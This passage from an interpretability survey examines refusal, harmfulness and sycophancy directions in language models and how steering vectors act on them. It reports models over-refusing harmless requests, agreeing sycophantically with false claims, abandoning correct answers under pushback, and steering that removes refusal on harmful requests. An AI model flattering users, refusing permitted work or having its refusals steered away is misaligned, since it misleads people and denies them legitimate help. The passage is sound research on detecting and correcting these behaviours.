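Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a model's refusal direction is distinct from the way its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They describe a model as judging a request to be harmful if the model's activations resemble those for harmful requests, regardless of how it then replies.

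Researchers compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests the model had refused and another for harmless requests it had answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless requests it had refused.

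Zhao and colleagues studied two Llama models and one Qwen model, and concluded that the models mainly encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. Their evidence came from harmless requests that a model had refused and harmful requests that it had answered. At the end of the request, the activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests, and the activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the activations were instead grouped by whether the model had refused or answered.

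The difference in means at each place gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either to Llama 3 made it refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so similar refusal rates don't show that the two edits do the same thing.

To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a harmless request, the unsteered model should answer "No", but adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". The same edit made the model decline an ordinary request and agree that the request was harmful, so the edit can't merely promote certain words. A later computation used the edited value as information about harm,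 which is close to what the use test requires.

Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which is weak evidence because "No" is both the correct answer and what a push toward refusal would produce. Reversing the direction on harmless requests tended to make the model answer "Certainly", which is more informative. If the direction encoded harm, reversing it should have made a harmless request seem even safer, and the answer should have stayed "No". The result makes sense if the direction mainly favors negative replies over affirmative ones.

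These findings explain how an edit can move the decision to refuse without changing what the model judges to be harmful. If u is the harmfulness direction and r the refusal direction, both of length 1, then adding αr changes the harmfulness reading h·u to

(h + αr)·u = h·u + α(r·u) ≈ h·u + 0.1α

A push of 10 toward refusal moves the harmfulness reading by only about 1. The order of the tokens matters too. In these models, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so an edit made after the request ends can't change the activations on the request itself. An edit to every token doesn't have this protection, and later layers may in any case transform what was added. (*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) is a case study of the circuits through which refusal vectors act.)

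Harm and refusal may be less separate than this account suggests. If the end of the prompt encoded only the decision to refuse, the direction from answered to refused requests should be the same whether the refused requests are harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues measured both directions in Gemma near the end of the prompt, and the cosine between them averaged about 0.10. The usual refusal direction there therefore seems to contain a good deal of information about harm. Zhao and colleagues did not study Gemma, so a difference between models may explain part of the disagreement.

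Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were similar across kinds of risk, while Joad and colleagues found them distinct. These results are easier to reconcile, because Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to safety, whose directions differed most from the rest.

### Whether refusal is a goal

By the use test, a refusal direction looks more like a motor command than a goal. A model steered toward refusal declines any request, and it may invent a danger if none is present. The maze mouse with an edited target, by contrast, took whichever corridors led there, as a system with a goal would.

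A better candidate for the goal is avoiding harm, which refusal is supposed to serve. The harmfulness direction is relevant to that goal, but it seems to encode whether a request is perceived as harmful, much as the mouse's channels encoded where the cheese was. Adding the direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful. It doesn't strengthen the model's goal of avoiding harm, and it would make over-refusal worse.

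Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that the two faults have different causes. They built a classifier from the harmfulness reading at the end of the request and applied it to the models' mistakes:

| Model | Wrongly refused requests classified as harmless | Wrongly answered requests classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

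When a model over-refuses, its activations usually classify the request correctly, so the error occurs in how the network turns that classification into a decision. The mouse had a similar problem when it registered distant cheese but went to the corner anyway. When Llama 3 or Qwen2 answers a harmful request, the classification is often wrong, or at least this classifier can't find a correct one. Steering the model more strongly toward refusal would hide that error without correcting it.

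Conditional steering uses a rule outside the network to connect the model's judgment that a request is harmful to its decision to refuse. When the condition vector detects harm, the rule steers the model toward refusing. The network's own connection between the two is unchanged, so the model still refuses the harmless requests it refused before. Because the rule relies on the model's judgment, it also misses harmful requests that the activations don't mark as harmful.

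For a chatbot, it is reasonable to argue that none of this matters if the model ends up refusing the right requests, and the results for conditional steering support that argument on easy cases. The argument is weaker for a model that uses tools and acts on its own, because such a model can cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. Making the model more likely to refuse that request would prevent the harm only if the model also left the task undone.

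## Sycophancy directions in language models

Sycophancy looks more like the CoinRun agent's failure than refusal does. Developers want a model to give accurate and useful answers, but they train it partly on people's ratings of its replies. People often rate agreement highly, so a model can score well by telling users what they want to hear. On this account, approval is a proxy for the intended goal of accuracy.

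The evidence for this account is mixed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, comes before any training on people's preferences. By the end of it, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A model that learned to agree by imitating agreeable text may have a habit of agreeing without any goal of pleasing people. (Many of the example replies came from models that had themselves had preference training, so ratings may still have had an indirect influence.)

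When a user states a falsehood and asks the model to confirm it, a goal of pleasing the user, a habit of agreeing, and a simple tendency to output "yes" all lead to the same answer. A vector that reduces sycophancy could therefore be correcting any of the three.

### "The Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round"

The usual sycophancy vector is the mean activation when the model agrees with the user minus the mean when it disagrees. Subtracting it should make the model agree less, but the calculation doesn't limit this effect to cases where the user is wrong. A test that uses only false claims can't detect whether the model also agrees less with true ones, because any drop in agreement with a false claim looks like an improvement.

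Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, proposed testing both sides of every topic. For example, the user tells the model in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round, and the model agrees or disagrees each time. A vector that targets only sycophancy should not change the model's agreement that the Earth is round.

Buchan used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its weights quantized (rounded) to 4 bits each. The 25 topics included common misconceptions, six settled facts, and matters of taste such as cats versus dogs. In each prompt, Buchan told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, gave the user's opinion, and asked for a "yes" or "no" with an explanation. Buchan made the vector from layer 8 activations taken just before the reply, then ran each statement 20 times with the vector and 20 times without it.

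On seven topics, the unsteered model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, and Buchan classified these topics as sycophantic. The model would tell one user that tea is better than coffee and another that coffee is better than tea. Testing only one side would have misclassified some topics. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference.

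Steering reduced agreement in every category where there was agreement to reduce:

| Topics | Change in agreement, first side | Change in agreement, second side |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste with no expected preference | −92% | −75% |
| Opinions on which training may favor one side | −65% | −25% |
| Common misconceptions (first side false) | −24% | −20% |
| Settled facts (first side false) | No change from under 6% | −20% |

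The model became less willing to agree that the Earth is round and that the Moon landing was real. A test on settled facts that used only false statements would have shown no harm.

The vector reduced agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93.2%, but reduced agreement on correct facts by only 14%, from 95.7%. (The 14% figure must exclude at least one fact, because the model endorsed one of the six correct statements only 55% of the time, which makes an average of 95.7% impossible.) Random vectors, tested on some of the items, produced a gap of 7 points between the two groups instead of 75. Because the starting rates were so similar, Buchan concludes that the vector doesn't push uniformly toward disagreement.

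But statements with similar agreement rates can differ greatly in how firmly a model agrees with them. Suppose it says "yes" to one statement with a probability of 95% and to another with a probability of 99.9%. Twenty trials will barely distinguish them, since the first statement would get 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time. The log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), are 2.9 for the first statement and 6.9 for the second. An edit that lowers both by 5 leaves them at −2.1 and 1.9, or probabilities of 11% and 87%. The same edit therefore reduces agreement by 88% in one case and 13% in the other, which is almost exactly the pattern Buchan found.

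Buchan only counted answers, so the experiment doesn't settle whether this is what happened, but the effect of the prompt is consistent with it. Without steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% when Buchan dropped the casual friend from the prompt and asked neutrally, so that agreement can't have been very firm. The model's agreement with correct facts stayed at 100% under the neutral wording, though it fell to 70% when Buchan added the vector at half strength.

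### What the model distinguishes

Buchan also tested whether the network represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. For each kind, Buchan found the main axes along which the activations vary, then compared the subspaces those axes span. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. The steering vector's projections onto the two subspaces were almost equal in size. Buchan interprets these results to mean that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, but that steering with this vector can't make use of the distinction.

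That may be right, but the comparison is confounded by subject matter. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as pets, seasons and drinks, while the factual ones concerned the shape of the Earth and the safety of vaccines. Activations for such different subjects would probably vary along different axes regardless of the kind of agreement, and a random split doesn't control for this because it mixes the subjects.

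The results come from one model and one method. Steering barely worked on a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement on sycophantic topics fell only from 96% to 85%, so Buchan couldn't run the same test there. (Steering effects also vary a good deal between inputs.)

### Separate directions for two kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They made three difference-in-means vectors: one for sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim; one for genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one; and one for praise, such as calling a mathematics professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is. Most of their data were simple sums and facts. They kept only questions the model could answer reliably without a user's opinion in the prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for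 sycophancy.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the network did not seem to distinguish between the two kinds of agreement there. The directions began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity was 0.07. The praise direction was nearly orthogonal to both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

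Vennemeyer and colleagues then added or subtracted each vector and measured all three behaviors. Their selectivity score for a layer is

selectivity = change in the target behavior / largest change in another behavior

with both changes in percentage points and the denominator set to 1 if it would be smaller. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed its target by 16.6 points and the most affected other behavior by 1.0. In the two smaller models the corresponding figures were 10.4 against 1.5, and 7.1 against 0.6. Not every layer worked. Depending on the model and the behavior, between 11% and 63% of layers gave a change of at least 3 points with a selectivity of 3 or more.

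These figures don't show whether the vectors are selective or of the kind that Buchan found. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim and almost always agreed with a true one, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A vector that made the model agree with everything would also have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement almost unchanged, because it was already near its maximum. Similarly, a vector that made the model disagree with everything would have lowered only genuine agreement.

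A second test avoids this problem. It used a set of 2,451 prompts based on common misconceptions, with no filter, and Qwen3-30B started out agreeing with a false claim in about half of its responses:

| Edit to Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtract the sycophantic-agreement vector | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Add the sycophantic-agreement vector | 52.7% | 6.3% |
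| Subtract the genuine-agreement vector | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Add the genuine-agreement vector | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Each vector mainly affected its own target, with selectivity scores of 4.5 and 2.9. This is the better evidence that the two directions do different things, because a single vector for agreement in general couldn't have produced both patterns. But a correction would require subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector, and that removed only 4.5 of the 49.8 points of sycophancy. It did spare true agreement, whereas Buchan's vector removed some true agreement along with most of the sycophancy.

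Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested longer conversations, in which a user presses a false belief over several turns. They used SYCON-Bench, which records the turn at which the model first stops challenging the user. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model stop 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither vector affected praise. The reported edits again made the model more sycophantic, so they don't show that subtracting the vector would make it keep challenging the user for longer.

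### How the contrast sets may explain the disagreement

The two papers sorted their examples differently, and a simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an activation contains a component A if the reply agrees with the user and −A if it disagrees. Suppose it also contains a component T if the reply is true and −T if it is false. The mean activations for the four kinds of reply are then:

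| | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | A + T (genuine agreement) | A − T (sycophantic agreement) |
| Disagrees with the user | −A + T | −A − T |

Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement. On settled facts, the model was nearly always right, whether it was agreeing that the Earth is round or disagreeing that it is flat. T therefore appears on both sides and cancels. Matters of taste have no T, so the contrast leaves 2A, a vector for agreement in general.

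Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. If each kind of reply is equally common, subtracting the mean of the other three from the mean for sycophantic agreement gives 4/3 × (A − T). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives 4/3 × (A + T). If A and T are at right angles, the cosine between the two vectors is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

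T is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1 in early layers, before the network has computed whether a reply is true. The cosine falls to 0 when T is as long as A. This matches the pattern in Qwen3-30B, where a cosine of 0.07 would mean that T is about 93% as long as A.

The calculation also shows how a vector could reduce agreement with false claims while preserving agreement with true ones. Subtracting A − T makes the model less inclined to agree and more inclined toward the truth. When the user's claim is false, both changes favor disagreement, and their total effect is proportional to |A|² + |T|². When the claim is true, the changes oppose each other, and the net effect is proportional to |A|² − |T|², which is zero if A and T are equally long. Subtracting A alone reduces agreement with true and false claims equally.

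If the calculation is roughly right, the two results are compatible. The network could have distinct directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement while representing only agreement and truth, without representing sycophancy itself. That might be good for correction, because "agree less and be more truthful" is close to what a developer wants. Running Buchan's paired statements with a vector made using Vennemeyer and colleagues' method would test the explanation directly.

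Other differences between the experiments may contribute. Buchan read activations before the model had replied, while Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of a reply, when it already contained a true or false answer. Buchan also steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers barely separate the two kinds of agreement. Layer depth can't fully explain the results, because Buchan's vector was just as unselective at layer 16.

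### Giving in under pushback

A model can also be sycophantic by abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it. For example, a model correctly says that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologizes and changes its answer.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect sycophancy in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. A probe on Gemma-3's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction had erratic effects that didn't grow steadily with steering strength. Steering worked better on a small set of middle-layer attention heads, which attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt.

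Pushback has its own version of the dual-stance test, because a model whose first answer was wrong ought to reconsider it. Genadi and colleagues published the accuracy of first and second answers and the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. The last row of this table follows from those figures by arithmetic:

| Share of questions, unless stated | Gemma-3, before | Gemma-3, steered | Llama-3.2, before | Llama-3.2, steered |
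|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 52.4% | 54.8% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Correct answers then abandoned (share of correct answers) | 40.7% | 34.4% | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| Second answer correct | 42.6% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| Wrong first answer put right | 11.5% | 17.7% | 12.2% | 10.9% |

Steering halved the number of correct answers Llama abandoned and only slightly reduced how often it corrected wrong ones. In Gemma, more than half of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. Both models could still correct wrong answers under steering, so this result is more encouraging for preservation than Buchan's. On Llama, however, steering brought second answers to 49.3% accuracy, only slightly above the 48.2% achieved with an instruction to stay truthful.

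The sycophancy direction that Genadi and colleagues found overlapped only slightly with truthfulness directions from earlier research. This is some evidence against explaining every sycophancy vector as a mixture of agreement and truth, at least when the sycophancy is a response to pushback.

Smaller models may not have a sycophancy direction. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively, and from a wrong answer to the correct one in only 12.5% and 14.0%.

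Aamir and Bin Adil recorded activations just before each second answer and compared cases where the model switched answers with cases where it kept its first answer to the same question. They evaluated the resulting direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher along it than a randomly chosen case without a switch. Chance is 0.5, and they had decided in advance that steering would be worth trying only if the AUROC was at least 0.70.

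Aamir and Bin Adil's direction appeared to pass easily with 52 examples from Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.81, but they had scored it on the same examples they used to make it. In 1,536 dimensions, an average over so few examples retains much of what is specific to each one, so every example scores well on a direction made partly from itself. When they held out whole questions and scored the direction on those, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With more data, the best layer reached 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, and the Llama result was no better than the method achieves with shuffled labels. They therefore never ran the steering experiment.

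To check their method, they looked for a direction marking whether the user had pushed back, and it scored a perfect 1.000. That rules out a broken pipeline but is little evidence of the method's sensitivity, since an extra message is about the easiest thing to detect in a prompt. A useful direction might still exist in individual attention heads, in larger models, or later in the reply.

The near-perfect probe in Gemma and the failed one in Qwen also measured different things. Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict a switch before it happened. Genadi and colleagues used labeled examples that included the model's second answer. A probe that reads activations from such a reply can succeed by recognizing an apology, whereas finding what led to the decision requires activations from before it.

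The two small models also differed in which kind of pressure affected them more. Qwen changed its answer more often after a bare "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than after a user said the answer had upset them (37.7%). Llama showed the opposite pattern, at 37.8% and 52.4% respectively. A tendency to avoid upsetting people would explain Llama's pattern better than Qwen's. Qwen seems more to treat doubt as evidence of a mistake.

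### Vectors for skeptical personas

A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't made from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) added vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, taken from a published library of personas, to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Each vector is the difference between a model's mean activation while it plays the role and its mean activation as an ordinary assistant. The researchers compared these vectors with a targeted one made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

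Each test question gave a user's view on a philosophical issue and two possible answers, one of which matched that view. The main score was the log-odds of the matching answer. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders to balance out Gemma's strong bias toward answer A.

| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, matching answers | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
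| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

On average, the persona vectors reduced the log-odds 68% as much as the targeted vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. The Qwen figure overstates their relative effect, because they reduced the number of matching answers only about 62% as much. Random vectors also lowered Qwen's log-odds substantially, by widely varying amounts, so part of the effect on Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

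To check whether the personas also made Qwen contradict true statements, Kelkar and colleagues gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times with the skeptic, judge or targeted vector, and also without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three replies left the answer unclear. This is the right kind of test, but it includes only eight cases where the user is correct. A model that contradicted 31% of true claims would still have about a 5% chance of getting all eight right. An AI system graded the replies without being blinded to which vector had produced each one.

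The names of the personas predicted their effects poorly. Conciliatory personas such as the peacekeeper had weak and inconsistent effects, though they should increase agreement if a skeptic reduces it. Adding a contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but subtracting one reduced it in Qwen. It is hard to see how making a model less contrarian could correct a goal of pleasing users.

The persona vectors were also nearly at right angles to the targeted vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. In Gemma, the small overlap pointed toward sycophancy, so it can't easily explain the reduction. Several different edits can evidently make a model agree less, so finding one that works doesn't identify what caused the agreement.

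### "Agree", "yes" and the letter A

Many sycophancy tests ask for a single letter or word, so a vector made from them could reflect a preference for a particular answer rather than sycophancy. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, and the model picks answer A or B. The researchers made their vectors from 450 such questions and made A the sycophantic choice in exactly half of them, so that a simple preference for one letter would cancel out in the average.

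In tests by Yang and colleagues, the models' preference for one answer letter affected the sycophancy results. On two-thirds of the questions, A stood for "Agree" and B for "Disagree". When the researchers steered strongly toward sycophancy, the models answered "Agree" more often even when the user's opinion called for "Disagree", so the measured sycophancy fell. The researchers then reran the test with the options in reverse order and measured the push toward a letter separately from the push toward the user's view. They report that a letter effect dominated the score at the layers where steering seemed to work best.

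Steering that only pushes a model toward answering A can easily look like it reduces sycophancy. Let m be the model's log-odds of choosing the sycophantic answer without steering, and let b be the amount steering adds to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of a sycophantic answer become m + b when that answer is A and m − b when it is B. If m = 1.6, the unsteered model gives the sycophantic answer 83% of the time. With b = 5, the probabilities become 99.9% and 3.2%. If the sycophantic answer is A on half the questions, the sycophancy score falls from 83% to 52% because the model now picks A almost regardless of the question.

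The three models that Yang and colleagues steered started with average probabilities between 79% and 83%, and the largest reductions brought them down to between 56% and 65%. A letter effect alone could have produced all of these reductions. Kelkar and colleagues' main score avoids this problem because it averages the log-odds over both orders, which cancels b exactly, but a letter effect could still change their count of matching answers.

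The vectors also affected written replies, not just the choice of an answer letter. Yang and colleagues used 20 open-ended prompts, such as one from a hiker who relies on moss to find north, and had another model rate the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering against sycophancy lowered the average rating by 11.0 points in one model, more than three times the standard error. The drops of 6.2 and 5.2 points in the other two models could be due to chance. Steering toward sycophancy raised the average by more than 20 points in those two but hardly changed it in the first.

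### A wish to please or a habit of agreeing

Testing the vectors on questions where "Disagree" would please the user is similar to the use test, in which a researcher keeps the edit fixed and moves the coin. A vector that strengthened a wish to please should favor "Disagree" for those users, but at high strength the vectors favored "Agree" for everyone, much like a constant push to the left wherever the coin is. The separation of praise from agreement also suggests that the vectors did not strengthen a general wish to please. If one such wish caused both behaviors and the vector for sycophantic agreement had changed it, praise should have changed too.

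The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that sycophancy vectors correct a misgeneralized goal of winning approval. Most of the evidence is consistent with the vectors changing how readily a model agrees, though those built from better-designed contrast sets may also push it toward the truth. Steering can still be useful, since it helped Llama-3.2 keep many more of its correct answers under pressure, whatever had made it give them up before.

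It is harder to determine how much of that tendency is only a readiness to say "yes". Buchan's prompts all asked "Do you agree?", and Yang and colleagues' open-ended prompts ended with phrases like "right?" and "isn't it?", so agreeing with the user nearly always meant saying "yes". A prompt like "I think the Earth is flat. Am I wrong?" would separate the two, because a sycophantic model would answer "no". A vector that reduces deference should make that "no" less likely, while one that only suppresses "yes" should make it more likely.

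## What later layers do with a steered activation

A vector that suppresses "yes" and a vector that reduces deference can produce identical answers on a whole test set but differ in how later layers use the altered activation. Those layers may pass the edit along to the output, where it makes "no" more likely. Or they may use it as the value of a variable, such as a position or a stored number, in further calculations. A goal would have to work in the second way, because the actions an agent needs to reach a coin depend on where the coin is and what is in the way.

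### Rewriting a stored value

Shih and colleagues looked for this second kind of effect in a task whose correct calculation they knew in advance. The model receives a starting state and a list of moves and has to output the final state. Each move flips one of two visible bits. A third, hidden bit depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to process them one by one to compute it correctly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. The task had two versions, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that define how a move updates the hidden bit.

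The model writes the hidden bit as a letter. The researchers edited the activation for that letter at layer 12 so that it stood for the opposite bit, and left the letter in the text unchanged:

h′ = h + P(μ_new − μ_old)

Here μ_old is the mean activation for the state the model had written, and μ_new is the mean for the same state with the hidden bit flipped. The edit is the difference between these means, which P restricts to 16 directions associated with the bit, out of 3,584 dimensions. The next bit the model wrote matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Random edits along the same number of directions produced a match in about 2% of cases.

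An edit that pushed the model toward one particular letter could also produce some matches. Suppose, to simplify, that the stored bit is 0, the edit changes it to 1, and the next move either keeps the bit or flips it:

| Next move | Model computes from the original 0 | Model computes from the edited 1 | Edit only pushes toward writing "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |

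A rewritten value and a push would give the same answer after "keep" but different answers after "flip". The move-swap control therefore holds the edit fixed and changes the move. Its score is the share of answers that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the other move, in cases where the two moves require different answers. A constant push would score 0. The model scored 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8. Because there are only two possible answers, its answers fit the actual move about 79% and 84% of the time.

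In another control, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real run where the model next wrote a bit that would be wrong for the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, so the copied activation mostly supplied a state without carrying over the answer from its original run.

The original model and a copy trained only on final answers did not compute from the edited value, although a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly from the same activation in both. This is expected, because the activation belongs to the letter that spells out the bit. In Q8, probes for the next hidden bit, which the model has to work out, reached at best 96.5% accuracy in the model trained to write every state and close to chance (50%) in the other two. In D8, however, these probes reached about 75% in the other two models, which still did not compute from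 the edited value.

When the trained model generated its own list of states, its final answer also followed the edited bit in 85% of D8 cases and 72% of Q8 cases, though in Q8 the first step after the edit fell just short of the pass mark set in advance. Agreement was higher in Mistral-7B, at 0.93 and 0.94.

### Vectors many times larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering vectors work like this. They used function vectors, which combine the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt began with ten examples. In a shuffled prompt the examples had the wrong answers, so "dog" might be paired with "gato", and adding the function vector at the last token was supposed to make the model do the task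 correctly again.

If the vector recreates what the network normally computes, then copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should also restore the task, and so should a vector no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The researchers measured how much each edit made the network favor the right answer over an alternative, as a fraction of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

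| Edit to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations at every layer from there on | 1 | 1 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Another task's vector, same length as the full vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length as the full vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

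Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times the size of the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect at natural size, and the same was true of the natural activation itself when copied in at a single layer. The full-strength vectors, like the out-of-range edits in Heist, may therefore reveal little about how the network normally selects a task.

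The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where no other vector of the same length produced a clear improvement. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one.

In the hidden-bit task, a function vector also produced the target next state in 64% of new Q8 cases, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But at most 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used. The two edits therefore mostly change different parts of the activation, although their outputs alone would suggest that one is a weaker version of the other.

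### Taking the vector away again

Because layers add to the residual stream, a researcher can insert a vector at one layer and subtract it at a later one. Suppose the intermediate layers write w in an ordinary run and w′ in a steered run. After the subtraction, the activation is

h + αv + w′ − αv = h + w′

Only the difference between w′ and w remains. If the intermediate layers had used the vector to create a new internal state, that state would be part of w′ and the behavior should persist.

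Shih and colleagues tested 14 vectors that steered their models successfully. For all 14, subtracting the vector again at an early block removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect did not survive until the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or blocks 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. By then, comparison vectors unrelated to the task were also affecting the answer.

This is good evidence that the network doesn't quickly convert the vector into a state of its own. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a steering vector could in principle maintain a goal only while it is applied. Similarly, a thermostat's setting is its target temperature, even though it controls the heating only until someone moves the dial.

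A test with reassigned answers bears on goals more directly. The researchers kept the task the same but varied which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the steering-induced change in the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

A vector that made the model favor the correct answer would have g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. A vector that favored label 0 regardless of the correct answer would have S = 0 and T = 1. The measured S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so the part of the effect that tracked the correct answer slightly favored the wrong one. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Unsteered, Qwen used the reassigned labels correctly 93% of the time, so it could follow the reassignment.

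### How far the size results reach

The 77-fold and 26-fold ratios come from one task and one layer in each of two models, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. Neither task involves anything like a goal. The single-layer transplant also left the earlier tokens, including all the wrong examples, unchanged, so the network may keep its representation of the task there or build it up over several layers.

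Other steering vectors can be much smaller. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a difference in means shrinks when the individual differences point in different directions. If one pair of examples differs by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4), each difference has length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3. These vectors sometimes work at or near their original length. A coefficient of 1 is enough to steer refusal in several models, and 1.5 to change the rhyme of a poem.

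A steering edit can move an activation along an unnatural path, as well as by an unnatural amount. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving activations in a straight line with moving them along a surface fitted to the model's own activations, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving along the surface keeps outputs close to those the model normally produces, while moving in a straight line leads to outputs far from them.

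### How a refusal vector travels

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. An attention head does two separable things. It decides how much to attend to each token, and it copies information from the tokens it attends to:

output at token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W hⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention score that token i gives to token j, and the matrix W determines what the head copies from the activation hⱼ. The scores for each token add up to 1. If steering adds αs to every token's activation and the scores stay the same, the output becomes

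Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W(hⱼ + αs) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W hⱼ + αWs

so the head adds the same vector, αWs, for every request. (A normalization step, left out here, rescales this vector but doesn't turn it.)

To find out which part of the mechanism matters, Cheng and colleagues blocked one part at a time while generating steered replies. To freeze attention, for example, at every token they also ran the model without steering, saved its attention scores, and made the steered run use them. The table shows the share of steering performance lost when each part was blocked, averaged over the three models.

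| What the researchers blocked | Steering toward refusal, harmless requests | Steering away from refusal, harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 6% | 11% | 8.83% |
| Changes in what heads copy | 67% | 61% | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 46% | 48% | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on multilayer perceptrons | 46% | 44% | 45.17% |

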